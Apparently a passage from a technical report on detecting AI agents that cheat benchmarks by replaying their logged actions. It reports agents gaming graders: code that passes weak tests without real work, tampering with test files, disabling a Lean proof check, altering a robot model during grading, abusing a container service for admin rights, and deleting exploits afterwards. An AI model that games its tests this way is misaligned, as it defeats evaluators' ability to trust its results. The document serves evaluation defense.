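Luo and colleagues didn't measure divergence, so their 2% replay failure rate can't replace the last row. The 2% prevalence is also invented. If only 2 runs in 1,000 contained an unlogged change, even the lowest divergence rate in the table would produce about ten false alarms for each real one.

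#### Comparing only what matters to the task

In the table, comparing only the database instead of everything cuts false alarms from 400 to 55. For the shop refund, an evaluator could compare orders, refunds, store credit and messages, and ignore login tokens and last-login times. Luan and colleagues' replay guarantee similarly doesn't require identical memory addresses, network delays or clock times.

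Ignoring too much makes the replay miss real changes, such as the unexplained $50 of credit. Suppose a narrow comparison lowers the divergence rate from 26% to 2% but also misses half of the unlogged changes. The evaluator then has about 30 flagged runs to investigate instead of 275. Of those, 10 contain real unlogged changes, but the comparison has missed another 10 runs that do too. It's safer to choose what to ignore by looking at the differences in honest test runs, before seeing the runs under suspicion.

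#### Replaying a flagged run again

If two replays of the same run print different random tokens, the evaluator knows the token varies on its own and can ignore it. An unlogged change, by contrast, appears in the live run but in none of the replays.

If three quarters of the 255 false alarms in the example come from values that change each time, replaying each of the 275 flagged runs twice more (550 extra replays) would identify about 191 of those false alarms. That would leave 64 false alarms and the 20 real cases, so nearly one alarm in four would be real.

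Two or three replays may not be enough to reproduce a rare event. Suppose one refund in four gets the random $50 bonus described earlier, and the live run received it. Three replays would all miss the bonus 42% of the time (0.75³), and the live credit would then look like tampering. Ten replays would all miss it about 6% of the time.

Repeating a replay also fails to reveal an error that every replay shares. In Liu and Lu's experiment, the two replays of each run always agreed on whether they matched the live run, and for 29 runs both failed the strict comparison. An evaluator who relied on this agreement would have suspected those 29 runs, although the main cause of the mismatches was how the replay handled random numbers.

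The two replays agreed partly because they used the same seed. With different seeds, the login tokens and reset codes would probably have differed between replays, and the evaluator would have identified them as random. A fixed seed helps reproduce the live run, but the extra replays of a flagged run should use different seeds, and preferably different dates and machines.

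## Which recorded cheating a replay removes and which it repeats

Researchers have collected thousands of runs in which agents cheated. In most of them, the agent cheated using ordinary logged commands, which a replay would repeat. Where a replay does help, it often helps only because the evaluator keeps the grader out of the replayed sandbox. None of the collections reports how its runs would score after a clean replay, so the judgments below are inferred from how each exploit worked.

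### What agents did in the collected runs

In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues published BenchShield, a system for detecting cheating in agent benchmarks, along with a collection of 456 runs chosen from more than 31,000 public ones. Three people reviewed each run. The reviewers found 419 episodes of cheating across 314 runs, or 69% of the collection. This percentage isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the team selected the runs and people had prompted some of the exploits.

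The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, after the agent had done some legitimate work. Replaying only the first half of a run would therefore miss most of the cheating.

For *Terminal Wrench*, a larger collection, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for ways to pass the tests of command-line tasks without solving them. The models succeeded in 3,632 runs. The table lists the paper's most relevant categories, and this report adds a judgment about replay. A run can belong to several categories.

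| What the agent did | Runs | Likely result of a full replay (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote code that passes the tests but does no real work | 2,243 | Repeated |
| Made up the expected output | 1,071 | Repeated |
| Followed the wording of the task but not its purpose | 849 | Repeated |
| Read the answers or the grader's code | 529 | Repeated if the agent typed in what it learned |
| Replaced or altered system programs | 428 | Repeated, but harmless if the grader has its own programs |
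| Tampered with shared data | 322 | Repeated, but harmless if the grader has its own copy |
| Manipulated timers, counters or scores | 236 | Repeated, but harmless if the grader measures out of the agent's reach |

The first category covers 62% of the runs. In those runs the log is complete, but even a perfect replay will pass the tests again because the tests are too weak.

None of the categories covers unlogged changes, which a replay detects best. This doesn't show that such changes are rare, because a model sorted these runs by reading their records, and an unlogged change may leave no trace there. But agents had little reason to avoid the log, since cheating through logged commands worked so often.

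### Cheating that a replay removes

A replay removes any unlogged change that the logged actions don't recreate, such as a correct answer file that an earlier run left in the output folder.

Edits to the grader's own files are a more common problem. A replay repeats any logged command that changes a test file, but the evaluator can leave the tests out of the clean environment and install them after the last action. The command then either fails because the file doesn't exist, or writes a file that the evaluator will replace. A failure also shows which command tried to change the tests.

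Whether a replay removes stolen answers depends on how they entered the agent's work. In the telecom case described earlier, a replay without internet access would stop at the command that downloaded the hidden answers. A replay that supplies recorded responses would include the same answers, and the run would pass. If the agent had read the answers and typed them in, the replay would repeat them even without internet access. An evaluator who saves responses for replay should therefore search them for the hidden answers first.

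Zheng and colleagues found another run on the same task in which the agent worked out the matches honestly from the supplied records. Both runs got full marks, so the result alone can't show whether the agent cheated.

Sometimes the leak is inside the starting image. Wang and colleagues cite a report that the model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the project's version history. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes preventing this by cleaning the version history, or building a fresh environment with only the required materials, before the agent starts. Cleaning only the replay's copy would work less well, because an honest agent may also have looked through the history, and its commands would then fail or print something different.

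An agent can also work out some answers without a leak. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the benchmark's code splits public data into training and test sets using a fixed random seed. The seed makes the benchmark repeatable, but it also lets an agent recreate the split. Wang and colleagues did this, recovered the hidden test labels and got perfect scores on 74 of 75 competitions. A replay would recompute the same labels and pass.

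### Cheating that a replay repeats

One task in the collections asks the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that agents faked the setup. They built empty software packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that reports the screen sizes with one that prints the expected text.

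All three involve logged commands, so a replay would fake the display again. Copying only the agent's product into a clean environment wouldn't solve this, because the task is to install software and leave it running, so the copy would also leave out an honest solution. A stronger test would help more, such as one where the grader opens a window at each size and takes a screenshot.

A logged command can start a process that keeps running in the background, as the dummy process does. Such a process could wait for the grader's files to appear and then change them, so installing those files late is not enough on its own. A replay starts the process again, although the timing may differ because the replay skips the model's pauses. Stopping all leftover processes before grading removes the threat, but it also breaks any task whose result is a running server.

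#### Products that change the check

The exploit can also be part of the agent's output. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The agent's proof file contained a setting that switched off the final check, followed by an invalid proof. The grader was isolated and rebuilt the whole project from scratch, but it applied the setting and gave full marks. A replay would write the same file and get the same result. To prevent this, the evaluator has to supply the checker's settings.

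SWE-bench has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its grader re-executes the agent's patch in a clean container and restores known test files, but it doesn't remove new files that the patch adds. Wang and colleagues added one such file, the nine-line configuration file described earlier, and passed all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset.

In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, the agent had to write a program that plans the movements of a two-legged robot. When the grader ran the program, the program first changed the grader's model of the robot so that its parts weighed almost nothing, and nearly any movement then passed. The action log shows only the agent writing its program, and even a complete record of the live run would miss the tampering, because it happens later, during grading. Here the evaluator should run the program in one environment, take only the planned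 movements from it, and test them in a separate environment with an untouched model.

If an agent's output file is in a format that can contain executable code, loading the file can run that code. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found graders that opened the agent's file in such a format. A plain data format avoids this.

#### Exploits that depend on the sandbox

A replay might repeat some logged tampering on one machine but not on another. In one run, an agent that lacked permission to write to the output folder found that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container. The agent used that service to write its answer with full administrator rights. The grader rejected the answer for other reasons, so the agent scored zero.

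If the evaluator replays this run on the same platform, the request will work again, but on a platform without the opening it will fail, and the evaluator will see a divergence at that command. Replaying on a different platform could therefore reveal such an exploit, but it would also cause more harmless differences in honest runs.

Agents sometimes remove the evidence of their cheating. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a model that deleted its exploit after running it. The end state may then look clean in both the original run and the replay. But if the log has both the command that created the exploit and the one that deleted it, the replay recreates the exploit before deleting it, so an evaluator can pause at that point to examine it. This is a good reason to save a state fingerprint after every action instead of only at the end.

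### When and where to install the grader

The evaluator should install the grader only after the last replayed action, but this isn't enough by itself. Terminal-Bench copies its tests into the container after the agent has finished, yet Wang and colleagues still passed every task they tried, because the tests relied on a download program that their agent had altered. On another benchmark, FrontierSWE, the agent got the maximum score on all 17 tasks by writing a winning score into the results file before the grader ran, and again when the grader was supposed to calculate the real one.

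A replay would recreate both traps before the grader ran. It is safer to save the replayed state and grade it from a separate environment with its own programs. That environment can read copied files and database rows, or send requests to a running server. It should store the score where nothing from the replay can write.

Zheng and colleagues estimate how much such separation helps. They divide the ways a score can go wrong into seven dimensions and trace each recorded exploit to see whether a given defense would have made it impossible. Four of the dimensions concern the boundary between agent and grader: the agent sees hidden material, the agent controls something that belongs to the grader, undeclared files reach the grader, or the score comes from an untrusted source.

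| Defense used alone | Exposed task packages it protects |
|---|---|
| A separate environment for the grader | 82–95% on each of the four boundary dimensions |
| An agent account with few permissions | About half, for hidden material and for control of the grader |
| Read-only task files | A third, for control of the grader |
| Blocking the network | 2% |
| A fresh environment for each trial | None |

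A "fresh environment for each trial" means that every live run starts from a clean copy. This made no difference in the study because the agents could do all their tampering after the run started. The study's defenses did not include replaying the finished run on another clean copy.

The figures show which recorded ways of cheating a defense would block, but an agent that finds one blocked may look for another. When Wang and colleagues patched ten benchmarks and attacked them again, almost all the original exploits failed, but new ones kept the success rate above half its earlier level on six of them.

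#### Errors that count as passes

Two of the seven dimensions, weak task criteria and lenient error handling, survived every defense. Weak task criteria survived for the reasons given above. Lenient error handling is a particular danger in a replay because honest replays also break fairly often.

A grader that passes any run without a failed test will also pass a run in which no tests ran. Wang and colleagues found this flaw in Terminal-Bench. They also found that an error during scoring in MLE-bench produces an empty score, which the benchmark doesn't count as a failure. If a replay damages the test program, such a grader may report a pass, and the evaluator will take the broken replay as confirmation of the live result.

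The evaluator should record these cases as ungraded. Wang and colleagues also recommend running a do-nothing agent on every task and investigating any score above zero. The equivalent for a replay is to grade the clean environment before executing any logged action. This check is quick and also catches a starting copy that someone made after the task was finished.

#### Grading in the agent's own container

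Some evaluators accept a shared container and try to make it safer. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, describe a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks in which an AI grader inspects and runs the agent's code where the agent wrote it. Their safeguards include:

- copying in the grading criteria only after the agent has finished
- stopping processes that the agent left running
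- ignoring instructions to AI systems that the agent left in its files
- checking the grader program's hash, and taking the grade from its own output instead of from a file the agent could change
- flagging altered system packages, a results file that already exists, or settings that could hide the agent's edits

Most of these safeguards would also apply to a replay that has to keep its grader inside the sandbox. The flags are especially useful there, because an evaluator can check for them after each action and find the command that raised one. Heiner and colleagues don't report how much cheating these sensible precautions prevented.

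### Other checks and how well they work

#### A trusted copy of the evaluator

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested a simpler defense, which calculates the score with a clean outside copy of the scoring script. Their agents tried to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, images and film reviews, and could edit the original script. Without protection, the agents edited it and inflated the score in about half of the runs, although nobody had told them to. With the clean copy, tampering with the score stopped working entirely.

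The exact rate should be treated with some caution because it combines equal numbers of runs from two agent setups, and one may have edited the script nearly every time while the other hardly ever did. Both language models were also small and old by current standards.

The trusted copy can test the finished model directly, without repeating the agent's steps. Median running time rose by 25% to 31% for the active agents, but by only about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the active agents triggering more evaluations.

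The trusted copy doesn't stop an agent from training a model on the test data. In scripted attacks, this succeeded every time until the researchers also blocked access to the data during training. Replaying the training could help only if the clean environment lacks the test data, because the command that reads it would then fail. Otherwise, the replay will train the model on the test data again.

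#### Tracing where an answer came from

Provenance tracing looks for the source of each value in the agent's answer. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) search the log to see whether a value appeared in the output of a command, in something the agent read, in text the agent typed, or nowhere. A correct value is suspicious if no command calculated it and no source supplied it. An AI judge then votes three times on each unclear case and finds cheating only if most of the votes support that finding.

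They applied this to 97 professional tasks and marked 10% to 51% of runs as gamed, depending on the model. A run counted as gamed if its answer had no traceable calculation behind it, which doesn't prove that the agent intended to cheat. For two of the models, they checked all 63 gamed verdicts by hand and agreed with every one.

In one run, an agent was supposed to calculate a value for a clinical task but copied it from the prompt, where it happened to appear. The run scored full marks. A replay would enter the same value and pass, but tracing shows that the agent never did the calculation.

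To test what the method misses, the researchers inserted correct answers into runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs where the inserted value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where a program wrote the value. The method therefore usually can't distinguish a script that prints a copied number from one that calculates it.

Replay could close part of this gap if the evaluator changes the data. *EnvLunch* (2026) uses this idea in training. An agent sees a result and has to reconstruct a series of actions that would produce it. The system runs the original and reconstructed actions in several altered copies of the environment and rewards the agent when the results agree. Printing the original answer fails because the right answer differs from copy to copy.

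Suppose a task asks for total sales, and the agent's script prints 8,450. An evaluator could add a sale of 100 to the data and replay the log. A script that calculates the total would print 8,550, while one with a fixed answer would still print 8,450.

This test works only when a program is supposed to produce the answer. In the shop example, an honest agent looked up a $40 lamp and then refunded $40. If the evaluator changes the price to $45, the replay still refunds $40, because the amount is fixed in the logged action and no model is running to respond to the new price. The test would wrongly flag most agents that read a value and then type it.

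#### Planted leaks and stronger tests

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat in its tasks, such as a hidden file with the solution, and automatically flags any agent that uses one. This check detects when an agent reads an answer, which a replay can't distinguish from honest work once the agent has typed the answer in. It misses any exploit that the designers didn't plant.

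Weak tests account for much of the recorded cheating, so improving them may prevent more of it than any change to the replay. Zhong and colleagues have one AI agent attack a grader, a second repair it, and a third confirm that an honest solution still passes. They then told a stronger model to carry out published exploits. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, the exploits' success rate fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal-Bench, it fell only from 50% to 39%. KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a single repair protects all of them, while each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests.

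#### Using a replay to watch more closely

Reading the log may reveal tampering recorded in it, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Bercovich and colleagues used a model to score runs for suspicious behavior. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it detected 82% of the cheating when given the agent's reasoning, but only 44% with only the actions and their results. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task, the log and the score, and it classified only 36% of runs correctly, worse than guessing.

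BenchShield did much better with records from outside the agent's view, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. It was right in 96% of the cases it decided. For the cheating cases in this test, Zheng and colleagues replayed the tool calls of 60 known exploits while BenchShield monitored them. It flagged 50, left 8 undecided, reported only that the task was vulnerable in 2, and cleared none.

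The best use of replay against logged tampering is probably to observe the tampering in more detail. The replay repeats the cheating, but the evaluator can now record every file change and network request, including details that nobody recorded in the live run.

An evaluator can also replay the log without a suspicious action to see whether the pass depended on it. If the run still passes, the action wasn't necessary. A failure is harder to interpret, because later legitimate commands may have relied on the missing step. In the Lean case, the agent had earlier tried to alter some stored build files but gave up, and that edit played no part in the result, so leaving it out of a replay should make no difference. Leaving out the setting that disabled the check should make the proof fail.
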